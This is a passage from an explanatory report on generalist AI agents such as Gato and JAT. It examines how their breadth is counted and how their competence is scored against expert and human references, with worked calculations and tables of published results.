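# Generalist agents with modest skill: what Gato and later game and robot policies show about breadth, competence and risk

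## What a generalist agent is

A generalist agent is an AI system that performs many different tasks using a single neural network with a single set of weights. Most networks that play games or control robots are specialists, trained for one task or a family of similar tasks and useless for anything else. The best-known attempt at a generalist is Gato, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it on 604 tasks, and the same network could then play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Later generalist agents include DeepMind's game agent SIMA 2 and the agent in *NitroGen* (2026), which learned hundreds of video games from recordings on the internet.

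Gato was rarely the best system for a given task. On Atari, it did worse than the specialist agents that supplied its training data, and its conversation was often superficial or wrong. If one network can attempt hundreds of tasks but does few of them well, in what sense is it general, and should it worry anyone?

Reed and colleagues thought it might. They imagined a network learning to fight in an arcade game and then fighting in a setting where that does harm, and they expected AI safety to become harder once agents control many different bodies. Two years later, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) repeated the first worry in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, but called the risk theoretical because they knew of no work showing that such agents transfer behaviour between domains.

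### One network, a game and a robot arm

The agent in that 2024 paper, called JAT, is a convenient example because its developers published raw scores for every game and control task. Two of those tasks are enough to define the terms we need. One is Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, and the other has a simulated robot arm press a button.

In both cases an agent interacts with an environment in a loop, which Murphy (2024) describes in general form in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives an *observation* from the environment and uses it to update an internal state. The *policy* maps that state to the next *action*, which changes the environment, and the agent then receives a new observation. When JAT plays Pong, the observation is a screen image shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and the action is a whole number that stands for a joystick move. When it controls the arm, the observation is a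 list of measurements, such as the positions of the gripper and the button, and the action is a short list of decimal numbers that move the arm. *Embodiment* means the body or interface through which the policy acts, here a joystick or an arm.

Pressing the button is one *task*. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share an environment. Pong and Breakout belong to the Atari domain, and pressing the button belongs to Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated manipulation tasks.

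A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. JAT is small, with fewer than 200 million weights. Some of its layers handle only pictures and others only lists of measurements, but they all convert their input into vectors of the same length. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then reads the sequence of vectors and predicts the next action. JAT uses the same network, without retraining, for both Pong and the button task.

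A network like this has to work out which task it is facing. A single frame is enough to identify an Atari game. Meta-World is harder because all 50 tasks use the same observation format and the same kinds of action, so two tasks can look alike at the start and differ only in what earns reward. Gato's developers dealt with this by first showing the network part of a successful demonstration. Gallouédec and colleagues gave JAT the latest reward with each observation. They suspected that JAT still confused some tasks and that this might explain why it never learned the basketball task, but their follow-up on ten Meta-World tasks found that the confusion reduced performance very little.

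### How the policy learns

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions from what the demonstrator observed. The method is decades old. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about an agent for the shooting game Quake, lists ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle, as an early case. The classic weakness of behaviour cloning is that errors compound. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake may reach a situation that no demonstration covered, where another mistake is more likely.

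*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy without demonstrations. The policy tries actions, the environment returns rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Murphy states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the whole run of the task. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and someone has to define the reward.

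JAT's training used both reinforcement learning and imitation. Its developers first trained a separate specialist for each Atari game by reinforcement learning, for 2 billion steps, and made specialists for the simulated robot tasks in the same way. They then recorded the specialists (roughly half a million interactions per Atari game) and trained one network to imitate them all. Gato's data for simulated control tasks also came from specialists. In both projects, then, separate specialists could already do most of the tasks before the generalist was trained, and the generalist combined their skills in one network. Demonstrations can also come from people. NitroGen's came from gameplay videos with an on-screen overlay of the player's controller inputs, so the videos supply the actions as well as the images.

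*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing network on data from a particular task. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one policy controlled 12 different humanoid robots and earned about 85% of the reward that a specialist for each robot earned. Fine-tuning the policy separately for each robot raised its reward to about 10% above the specialists'. That is a good argument for starting from a generalist, but fine-tuning for 12 robots produces 12 sets of weights, so the second result doesn't describe a single network that controls all of them.

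*Zero-shot* use means attempting a new task with no demonstrations of it and no further training. JAT's published scores are not zero-shot, since its developers tested it on the tasks it had trained on. Discussions of "general" agents can include both kinds of results, even though they measure quite different things.

### Scoring a policy against an expert

Raw scores are useless for comparing tasks. A return of 50, as *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, might be excellent on one task and poor on another. (A *return* is the total reward from one attempt.) The usual remedy is the *expert-normalised score*, which the benchmark *D4RL* (2020) defined as

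score = 100 × (agent − random) / (expert − random)

where "agent", "random" and "expert" are the average returns of the policy under test, of a policy that picks its actions at random, and of a reference expert. Zero means no better than chance, and 100 means level with the expert. Higher and negative scores are both possible, unless the evaluators cut them off.

Take Pong. Random play averages −20.7 points, JAT's expert averages 21.0, and JAT itself averages 13.7. The agent is therefore 34.4 points above chance, out of the 41.7 points that separate chance from the expert, and 100 × 34.4 / 41.7 comes to about 82%. Here is the same calculation for five of JAT's tasks, all from the one network:

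| Task | Domain | Random | Expert | JAT | Expert-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Atari | −20.7 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 82% |
| Breakout | Atari | 1.7 | 703.0 | 8.8 | 1% |
| Asteroids | Atari | 719.0 | 177,011.1 | 1,385.3 | 0.4% |
| Button press | Meta-World | 31.7 | 643.1 | 560.0 | 86% |
| Basketball | Meta-World | 2.8 | 628.0 | 1.6 | about 0% |

Skill varies as much within a domain as between domains. JAT is respectable at Pong but nearly hopeless at Breakout, though both are bat-and-ball games, and results on the robot tasks are similarly uneven. An average over tasks would hide this variation, and choosing the expert and counting the tasks raise further difficulties.

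An average also doesn't show how consistent a policy is. The standard deviation of JAT's Pong score was 13.3 points, against 0.2 for the expert. The expert wins by nearly the maximum margin every time, while JAT's 82% averages very good games with bad ones. This inconsistency hardly matters in a video game, but it would matter a good deal for a robot arm working next to a person.

### Algorithm, weights or interface

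People in this field call several different things "general", and conflating them causes much confusion. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of game AI, separates three things a developer can reuse from one task to the next: the learning algorithm, the trained weights, and the interface through which the agent acts.

DreamerV3 is the standard example of a reusable algorithm. It learns a model of its environment and improves its policy by practising inside that model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains without changing its hyperparameters, the settings that researchers normally adjust by hand for each new problem. It matched or beat the best specialised methods in those domains, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the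 game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human data. Reusing the same algorithm and settings saves researchers a lot of work, but DreamerV3 trains a new network for each task. The network that finds diamonds was never trained on Pong and would play it badly. Hafner and colleagues suggest sharing a single world model across domains as a direction for future research.

Gato and JAT each use the same weights for all their tasks. In 2022, Reed and colleagues distinguished Gato's single network from the common practice of using the same architecture and settings across tasks but different weights for each. Gato needed expert demonstrations and, as Hafner and colleagues observe, cannot improve on its own. DreamerV3 can, but it requires training a separate agent for every task.

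The third candidate is the interface. A program that reads the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse can connect to almost any game or desktop application, however that application works internally. Cradle, for example, combines this interface with modules for planning and memory, and according to *GTAGym* (2026) it made progress through the main story of the commercial game *Red Dead Redemption 2*. Other projects standardise on an easier interface. Orak, a test suite of 12 games, gives agents a structured software interface instead of raw keys and mouse movements. Luo and colleagues warn against treating success through the two kinds of interface as equivalent, because an interface that lists the legal actions or handles the walking does part of the task for the agent.

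A shared interface lets an agent act in many environments but doesn't make it skilled in any of them. This access can still create risks. *GameWAM* (2026), which presents a game-playing model, cautions that models operating a general keyboard-and-mouse interface could in principle be adapted to other software, so anyone deploying them more widely should consider authorisation and misuse.

The three kinds of reuse can occur together. SIMA 2, for example, has shared weights and acts in many different games. But the three kinds support different claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. In this report, "generalist agent" always means a network that performs many tasks with one set of weights. Luo and colleagues stress that doing this is a different achievement from coping with a game the network wasn't trained on, which needs its own test.

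### Breadth and competence

*Breadth* is the range of tasks on which a system does better than chance. *Competence* is how well and how reliably it performs a given task, measured against a stated reference such as the expert in the formula above. A success rate often gives most of the information needed to evaluate a single-task policy. According to *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, evaluating a generalist also means assessing its range of skills and how well they work with objects, surroundings, instructions and robots that were absent from training.

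JAT's Asteroids result shows how little competence breadth can require. Asteroids counts towards JAT's breadth because the agent scores nearly twice as much as random play, but it scores less than a hundredth as much as the expert. A list of games that JAT "can play" would not distinguish Asteroids from Pong.

Broad systems are not necessarily mediocre, though. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, a study from Apple, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI models command robots directly through a software harness that stayed the same from one robot to the next. Zero-shot, the agent succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials, covering twelve tasks and three robot set-ups. It failed about one-twentieth as often as a strong vision-language-action model, which is a pretrained vision and language model further trained to output robot actions. Twelve tasks is a small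 sample of what people want robots to do, and the harness presumably contributed to the agent's success, but the result is enough to show that breadth does not always reduce skill.

Some definitions of *generality* require only breadth, while others also require competence, the ability to learn something new, or some mixture of these. JAT is general by the first kind of definition, but doubtfully so by the others. DreamerV3 can learn a wide range of tasks, but only one at a time, so it generally fares worse on breadth and better on the other criteria.

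## Gato: one network trained on 604 tasks

Before Gato, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had been trying since at least 2015 to train one network to do many tasks. The problems they ran into help explain how Gato works and where it falls short.

### Earlier networks for many tasks

In 2015 the usual way to learn an Atari game was the deep Q-network, or DQN. In this reinforcement learning method, a network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It worked well for one game at a time. But when Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained a single DQN on ten games, it did no better than chance on most of them. They thought the policies for different games were interfering with each other, and that rewards on very different scales made an already unstable method even less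 stable.

So they trained in two stages. First, a separate DQN learned each of the ten games. Then one new network, the student, learned to reproduce the choices of all ten DQNs. Before the student trained on them, a formula turned each DQN's reward estimates into probabilities, sharply peaked on the best action, so that a game with huge scores no longer outweighed the others. The student averaged 89.3% of its teachers' scores, ranging from 32% on Space Invaders to 155% on Seaquest. It had a separate output layer for each game and a label identifying the game, neither of which Gato later used.

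In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) developed much the same idea, but with a single output layer for all 18 Atari actions. They describe their network as close to expert level on seven of eight games. That's a little generous, since its average score late in training was 59% of the expert's on Crazy Climber and 68% on Space Invaders. On the eighth game, Seaquest, it was 28%.

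Actor-Mimic also addressed the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. The student played the games itself during training, and the experts supplied the right action for each situation it reached. Parisotto and colleagues argue, under simplifying assumptions, that the student's shortfall then grows in proportion to the length of the game. If the student sees only situations that the expert reached, the shortfall can grow with the square of the length. Gato learned entirely from recordings, so it lacked this protection.

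Parisotto and colleagues then tested transfer by training a larger network on 13 games and using its weights as the starting point for learning seven new ones. This helped greatly in Breakout, where the pretrained network scored 102 after two million frames, against 5 for a network that started from random weights. Pong was one of the training games, and a network that can already track a ball and a paddle has less to learn in Breakout. Pretraining also sped up learning in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. It made no clear difference in Gopher, and it seemed to hinder learning in the tank game Robotank, where the pretrained network scored 23 after ten million frames, against 34 for one trained from scratch.

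*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) introduced MultiModel, a network that learned eight tasks outside games, including speech recognition, image classification, captioning, parsing and translation. Small sub-networks converted images, sound and text into a common format for a shared body, and a command such as "To-English" specified the task. MultiModel performed well below the best specialists. Its top five guesses included the right label for 86% of ImageNet images, when the record was 95%. But compared with the same design trained on one task at a time, it lost almost nothing on tasks with plenty of data and improved on tasks with little. Its accuracy on speech was 41%, against 23% for the version trained on speech alone. Even training on image classification seemed to help slightly with parsing, as the share of sentences parsed perfectly rose from 11.7%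 to 12.7%.

Reinforcement learning on many tasks at once became practical when Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) built *IMPALA*, a system in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. They scored it with the usual formula, but with a human player in place of the expert. On 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, one network averaged 49.4%, while 30 separate specialists averaged 44.5%. Part of that lead came from an automatic procedure that tuned the generalist's settings during training. With the same kind of tuning as the specialists, the generalist scored 46.5%. On Atari, the specialists did much better, with a mean score of 958% of human level, compared with 177% for one network trained on all 57 games.

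The generalist's median score on Atari was only 59.7% of the human reference. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) traced much of the problem to the size of the rewards. Games with large or frequent rewards cause large changes to the weights, so training concentrates on those games. To correct this, they kept a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each game, and trained the network on (G − μ)/σ instead of the return G. The median rose to 110.7%, so the single network beat the human reference on at least 29 of the 57 games.

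A network had already played Atari at roughly human level four years before Gato appeared. Gato stood out because it also performed tasks other than games, without using a separate output layer for each task.

### Turning everything into tokens

Language models work with *tokens*, whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text. Reed and colleagues converted all of Gato's observations and actions into tokens too, joined them into one flat sequence, and trained a transformer on it.

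Text fragments are numbered below 32,000. Button presses are already whole numbers. Joint torques, the commands that drive a robot's motors, are decimals between −1 and 1, so Gato's developers divided that range into 1,024 equal bins and added 32,000 to the bin number to get the token. A torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. The middle of that bin is about 0.2998, so converting the token back into a torque changes it very little.

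Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, and they need an extra step before binning:

F(x) = sign(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

This function compresses large values far more than small ones. A reading of 0.5 becomes 0.39, a reading of 5 becomes 0.61, and a reading of 50 becomes 0.84. Each tenfold increase adds a similar amount to the result, so differences between small readings are preserved more finely than differences between large ones. Any reading above 256 becomes 1.

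Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A small image-processing network turns each patch directly into a vector that the transformer can process, without first assigning it a number from the vocabulary. Each patch then takes a place in the sequence like any other token. Gato also encodes each patch's position as a fraction of the image's height and width, so the same scheme works for images of different sizes.

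Gato's developers give a worked example with an image of 80 by 64 pixels, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 patches. If an Atari frame has that size, one moment of the game becomes 22 tokens: 20 image tokens, then a separator that marks the end of the observation, then one token for the joystick move. For a robot arm, the sequence would contain the patches from the camera image, the binned joint readings, the separator, and one token for each number in the motor command.

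The transformer that reads these sequences has 24 layers and about 1.2 billion weights. This was small even in 2022, when Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion. The developers kept Gato small so that it could run fast enough to control the real robot.

### What the network learns to predict

During training, the network repeatedly sees part of a sequence and predicts the next token. The *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

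loss = − Σ m(l) × log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every position l in the training sequences and p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is small when the network gave the correct tokens high probability.

The mask m(l) equals 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 for anything else, such as an image patch, a joint reading or a separator. In the Atari example above, only one of the 22 tokens contributes to the loss. The network can use the whole picture to choose a joystick move, but it isn't trained to predict what the picture will look like next.

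Gato's training, then, is behaviour cloning on control tasks and ordinary language modelling on text. On control tasks, Gato learns to predict the demonstrator's action, such as a button press. It isn't trained to model the environment, as DreamerV3 is, and it isn't rewarded for a high score in a game.

A network can have a low loss on held-out data and still act badly. Gato's developers found that this loss did not correlate well with the return the agent earned on held-out tasks, so they reported only returns. One would expect this if small errors compound.

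### Where the demonstrations came from

Most of the control data came from specialist reinforcement learning agents. For each standard Atari game, Gato's developers trained an agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 episodes during training. Other specialists supplied the data for simulated bodies and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent follows written instructions, the developers recorded 100,000 episodes per level from the scripted bot that comes with it, which has access to information hidden from an ordinary player.

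Gato's DeepMind Lab data came from another multi-task agent, an IMPALA-type system trained jointly on 18 levels. The remaining data included recordings of real and simulated robot arms stacking objects, and large collections of text and images.

The developers recorded many of the specialists while they were still learning, so the recordings included many poor early attempts. They filtered these out by keeping only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. This gave Gato better examples to copy, but it presumably also removed many of the episodes in which an agent got into serious trouble, and those might have taught Gato something about recovering.

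This filtering makes Gato's competence depend on that of its teachers. A student can occasionally outperform its teacher, as Rusu and colleagues' student did on Seaquest, but imitation doesn't specifically train it to do so.

### How Gato acts

An operator normally starts Gato on a task with a *prompt*, such as part of a successful demonstration. The prompt goes through the same conversion into tokens and begins the sequence. Gato uses it to identify the task, much as a language model uses the opening lines of a document to predict what kind of text should follow. Training prepared Gato for this because a quarter of the training sequences began with a prompt from another part of the same task's data.

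The environment then supplies its first observation, and Gato adds the observation's tokens to the sequence. The network computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Pong, one token is a complete action. If a robot arm's command consists of four numbers, Gato picks them one at a time, adding each to the sequence so that the next pick takes it into account. The tokens then become motor commands, the arm moves, the camera delivers a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

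Gato can process at most 1,024 tokens at once. An Atari game takes 22 tokens per timestep, so this covers about 46 timesteps. At 15 decisions a second, the rate in Rusu and colleagues' experiments, that is about three seconds of play, and the prompt takes up some of the same space. Three seconds of play is enough to tell where the ball is going, but too little to include a record of which rooms of a maze the agent has already searched or a long demonstration of an unfamiliar task.

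Gato appears to group similar tasks internally. For 11 tasks, its developers averaged the network's internal vectors from halfway through its layers and plotted the results. Sequences from the same task clustered together, and tasks from the same domain tended to be near each other. A task the network had never trained on, swinging up a pole on a cart, landed beside another task from the same domain. This is encouraging, but a network can represent what kind of task it has been given without being able to perform it.

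### Results on the tasks it trained on

Gato's developers ran it 50 times on each simulated control task and compared its average score with that of the expert behind the training data. Gato's expert-normalised score was above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 games and scored more than twice the human average on 11 of them. Its training data covered 51 standard Atari games, so it was below the average human on more than half. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues' agent had passed its human reference on a larger share of games, although the test conditions differed and that agent learned directly from rewards and played only Atari. Gato did not advance the state of the art in Atari, and a network of the same design trained only on Atari did better, reaching human level on 44 games.

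Gato did better on the instruction-following tasks in BabyAI, where it reached over 80% of the expert's score on all but three levels. On the hardest level it scored 75%, close to one published specialist at 77% but well behind a newer one at 90%. Each specialist had trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations.

In Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, Gato exceeded 50% of the expert's score on 44 of 45 tasks, 80% on 35, and 90% on only three. These results are probably the fairest example of the modest competence people associate with Gato.

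Gato's results were more divided on the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent controls simulated bodies. When Gato received joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, it scored above 80% on 18 of 30 tasks, between 50% and 80% on only three, and below 50% on nine. Gallouédec and colleagues later found an even wider spread when they tested JAT on a similar set of bodies. JAT reached 102% of the expert's score on a swimming body but 10% on a humanoid. The humanoid's many joints do not by themselves explain the spread, since JAT also reached only 24% on balancing a single pole, one of the simplest of these tasks.

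In the robot tests, an arm had to stack a red object on a blue one. For the harder version, the developers kept five sets of object shapes out of the training data and let Gato attempt each set 200 times on the real robot. It succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 49% for a published baseline trained only for stacking. With 1,000 attempts, a gap of 1.2 percentage points is well within chance, so the results are best treated as a tie. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% on the hardest set of shapes to 76.5% on the easiest.

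When the training data did include the test shapes, an earlier version of Gato succeeded 75.6% of the time and the baseline 74.6%. The differences were much larger on some sets of shapes. On one set, Gato succeeded 58% of the time and the baseline 76%, while on another Gato succeeded 95% of the time and the baseline 78%.

The stacking result is good evidence that one network can learn hundreds of other tasks without getting worse at a physical one. But Gato and the single-task baseline were both poor stackers, failing about half the time on unfamiliar shapes, and a robot with that failure rate would be of little use in a factory.

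Language was Gato's weakest area. Its replies in conversation were usually relevant but often superficial or false, even in the dialogues its developers hand-picked for publication. For captions, they published the first three that Gato produced for each picture, unselected. The captions for one picture described a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck in the middle of a road, and a truck parked by rocks with a kite painted on its back. These can't all be right. Gato picks tokens partly at random, which explains some of the disagreement, but a reliable captioner would at least be consistent about whether the subject was a man or a truck.

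### Learning tasks it had not seen

The results above, apart from those on new shapes and new pictures, concern tasks in Gato's training data. An agent with real breadth should also learn new tasks more easily, and Gato's developers ran several experiments to test whether Gato did.

The most attractive way to teach Gato a new task would have been to put a demonstration in the prompt, as people do with language models. But prompting gave no clear gain in new environments. The developers attributed this to the short context, because demonstrations convert into extremely long sequences and 1,024 tokens can't hold enough of one to be informative. *REGENT* (2024) presents a later agent that adapts to unseen environments from its context alone, helped by a system that retrieves relevant data, so the failure was not inherent in using one network for many tasks.

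Gato's developers instead tested fine-tuning on four tasks they had kept out of training, using between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each. To save computing power, they used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million weights. They compared four starting points: a network pretrained on all the data, one pretrained only on data from the new task's domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with no pretraining. The table shows how the pretrained versions did.

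| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly (Meta-World) | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collect apples in order (DeepMind Lab) | No better than same domain only | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

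Comparing the first two columns isolates what the other domains contributed. They helped on the pole and assembly tasks, where the agent works from lists of measurements, but added nothing for apple collecting, because experience of other DeepMind Lab levels was already enough. Pretraining on text and images alone did help with apple collecting, possibly because DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural and resemble the photographs in the training data.

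All of these scores are better than a user would get, because the developers tested each network repeatedly during fine-tuning and reported its best smoothed score. A user would have to decide when to stop fine-tuning. The developers scored every starting point this way, so the method shouldn't have much effect on which did best.

Boxing is an awkward case because the network with no pretraining seemed to learn it better than any of the pretrained ones. Gato's developers suggest that Boxing looks very different from everything else in the data. But even pretraining one network only on other Atari games didn't help. Rusu and colleagues had remarked in 2015 that, unlike photographs of the real world, Atari games share a format but not a common visual character. Actor-Mimic's results fit this too. Knowing Pong helps with Breakout because both have a ball and a paddle, but knowing a collection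 of unrelated games may not help with Boxing at all. Atari games may be grouped together more because they make a convenient benchmark than because they require related skills.

Gato did much better with the robot arm. Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations of stacking the unfamiliar shapes was enough for it to match the expert that had provided them. With 100 to 1,000 demonstrations it did better than the expert, and with 5,000 its performance fell slightly. Larger versions of the network needed fewer demonstrations than smaller ones.

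The developers also tested whether Gato could learn a new stacking goal. Every stacking episode in its training data showed the arm putting the red object on the blue one, and they wanted it to put the blue object on the green one. A person guided the real arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes, and the developers fine-tuned Gato on these together with some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). It typically moved towards the blue object and sometimes lifted it onto the green one, but it almost never produced a stable stack.

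This huge difference shows that pretraining can make a few hours of human demonstration much more effective, but it is much weaker evidence for the value of breadth. The network trained from scratch had only the blue-on-green data, whereas Gato had already trained on many red-on-blue stacks by the same kind of arm. A fair test of breadth would compare Gato with a network pretrained only on red-on-blue stacking, which would also have learned to grip an object and set it down. Training on Atari and conversation may have contributed to the 60%, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

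## How breadth is counted and competence is scored

A count of tasks depends on how one task is distinguished from another. Gato's developers counted 604, but another reasonable rule would give a very different number for the same training data. Similarly, a competence score of 80% means little unless we know whose performance counts as 100% and how many attempts the score is based on.

### What makes two tasks different

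Tasks can differ in their goals, rules, appearance or controls, and some of these differences matter much more than others. Luo and colleagues point out that a new map in a video game usually changes the layout but keeps the rules and controls, whereas a new mode can change the rewards, the opponents or the rules. They cite Atari experiments in which a policy could fail when the mode changed within a single game. Switching to another game is a bigger change, but an agent may still manage with skills that many games share, such as navigation.

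A practical way to test whether two tasks are different is to check whether being good at one makes an agent good at the other. By this test, some of Gato's apparent duplicates are different tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite appears in its training data once with joint positions and similar measurements, and again with images only. The simulated bodies and goals are the same, yet Gato averaged 63.6% of the expert's score from measurements and 26.3% from images. The comparison is rough because different specialists supplied the two sets of demonstrations. Two further versions alter the bodies, for example their size, density and joint stiffness. In the milder version these properties change by only 5% to 10%, so it seems generous to count the altered bodies as new tasks.

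Reed and colleagues list 596 control tasks in 16 datasets. The other eight of Gato's 604 "tasks" are collections of text and images. The table shows each control dataset's number of tasks, its share of Gato's training, and Gato's average expert-normalised score where the developers listed one.

| Dataset | Tasks | Share of training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 9.4% | 91.4% |
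| Atari, standard games | 51 | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| BabyAI | 46 | 9.1% | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 45 | 9.0% | 87.0% |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with limbs removed) | 38 | 8.2% | 62.9% |
| Control Suite, measurements | 30 | 4.6% | 63.6% |
| Control Suite, images | 28 | 7.1% | 26.3% |
| Atari, alternative games | 28 | 10.0% | 57.8% |
| Control Suite, slightly altered bodies | 26 | 3.0% | – |
| Control Suite, strongly altered bodies | 26 | 3.0% | – |
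| Procgen (Atari-like games with generated levels) | 16 | 5.3% | 60.8% |
| Manipulation Playground | 4 | 1.7% | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | 1 | 1.3% | 68.0% |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 1.3% | 58.0% |
| Block stacking, real robot | 1 | 1.3% | – |
| Playroom | 1 | 1.3% | – |

DeepMind Lab supplies 43% of the control tasks. The developers collected data on 255 of its levels and held one out. Eighteen of the levels generate a new map for every episode. The other 237 are handcrafted, and each tests a skill such as walking up stairs or using a particular tool. Little changes between episodes of a handcrafted level except the wall colours and lighting.

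A level about stairs counts as one of Gato's 604 tasks. Sokoban also counts as one, though the agent has to plan ahead because one badly pushed box can make the puzzle unsolvable. MassiveText, a huge collection of web pages, books, news articles and code, counts as one too. The total therefore exaggerates Gato's breadth in some places and understates it in others.

### An effective number of domains

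One way to correct for such a lopsided count is to compute an effective number of domains:

effective number = 1 / Σ p²

where p is each domain's share of all the tasks. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species. Sixteen domains of equal size would give 16, while a collection with nearly all its tasks in one domain would give a number close to 1.

If we treat each of Gato's 16 control datasets as a domain, the effective number of domains, which is the inverse of the sum of squared task shares, is about 4.6. DeepMind Lab's share is 0.43, and the square of that share makes up 84% of the sum. Reed and colleagues published the task counts but not this index, so we calculated the 4.6 from their data.

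The answer depends on how we group and weight the tasks. Merging the four versions of the Control Suite, the two Atari sets and the two stacking sets lowers it from 4.6 to 4.0. Weighting each dataset by its share of training instead of its share of tasks raises it to 11.4, because the developers mixed the datasets fairly evenly during training. The 11.4 better describes what Gato was trained on, while the 4.6 is mainly useful for showing that the headline count can mislead.

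The index also treats Atari and Procgen as unrelated, though both consist of simple video games, and treats the 51 standard Atari games as interchangeable, though they may have little in common. It excludes the text and image datasets and doesn't measure how well Gato performed.

The same imbalance affects Gato's average score. Across the 12 datasets with listed scores, Gato averages about 76% if every task counts equally and 65% if every dataset does. Reed and colleagues weighted datasets equally when they compared networks of different sizes, averaging within each domain and then across domains. But their best-known result, that Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, counts each DeepMind Lab level as much as the whole of Sokoban. Gato averaged 91.4% on those levels, so if it never scored above 100%, it scored above 50% on at least 210 of them, and nearly half of the 450 tasks could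 come from this one environment.

### Training on a thousand games, testing on ten

Training on a task doesn't guarantee that an agent can do it. Gato's developers tested it on almost all the simulated tasks it had trained on, so its breadth of testing is close to its breadth of training. NitroGen's developers trained it on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games but tested it on only 30 tasks in 10 games.

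The training data is also spread unevenly across its more than 1,000 games. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours of video each, so together they account for at least 15,000 hours, or more than a third of the total. The 91 games with over 100 hours each make up at least 56%. Only 846 games have more than one hour, so at least 150 have an hour or less.

The test tasks were also not a random sample. The developers chose five 2D games and five 3D games, and within them picked tasks where the opening image gives enough context to act correctly. That makes sense for an agent that doesn't take written instructions, but it means we can't infer from the results how NitroGen would do on a typical game from its training data. The evidence supports the claim that it trained on over 1,000 games, but not that it can play them.

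This gap exists in large part because testing takes a lot of work. People had to judge whether NitroGen succeeded. Robots are even harder to test because, as *X2Real* notes, each trial needs a robot and often someone to arrange the scene, watch for danger and reset everything afterwards.

### Whose performance counts as 100%

An expert-normalised score depends on which expert the evaluators choose. JAT scored 8.8 points in Breakout, which normalised to only 1% because its expert averaged 703. The standard human reference for Breakout is only 30.5 points, according to the table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Against that reference, JAT's normalised score is 100 × (8.8 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 25%. Switching to the human reference also raises its Pong score from 82% to 97%.

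The human reference is less reliable than it looks, because papers disagree about how skilled the players were. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* traces its human scores to the team that developed DQN and calls the players professional. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trace the usual human baseline to the same team but call it a beginner's.

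The world records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected for 58 Atari games give their label some support. On the usual scale, where 100% is the human baseline, the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the strongest Atari algorithms of the time, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but 4.2% when they rescored it with the record as 100%. It beat the record in only two games.

This comparison puts the algorithm at a disadvantage because a record is the best result anyone has registered, while Rainbow's score is an average over many games. Record holders also played for hours, whereas evaluators normally stopped agents after 30 minutes. But lifting the time limit raised the median only from 2.6% to 2.8% in Toromanoff and colleagues' tests, which used stricter rules than the original ones.

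A human reference score can also come from a single person. GameWorld, a suite of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, includes a "novice" and an "expert" score, and Luo and colleagues note that each comes from one participant. GameWorld records both progress (with partial credit) and outright success. The best agent in the comparison used an older Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and reached 41.9% progress and 21.2% success. That is 65% of the novice's progress but 27% of the expert's success rate, so the same agent could be described as about two-thirds as good as a person or about a quarter as good, depending on the participant and measure chosen.

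Gato's reference is the agent that supplied the demonstrations. For each task, Reed and colleagues took the recorded episodes in order, averaged the returns over a sliding window, and used the highest average as the expert's score:

expert score = highest value of (R₁ + … + R_W) / W over all windows of W consecutive episodes

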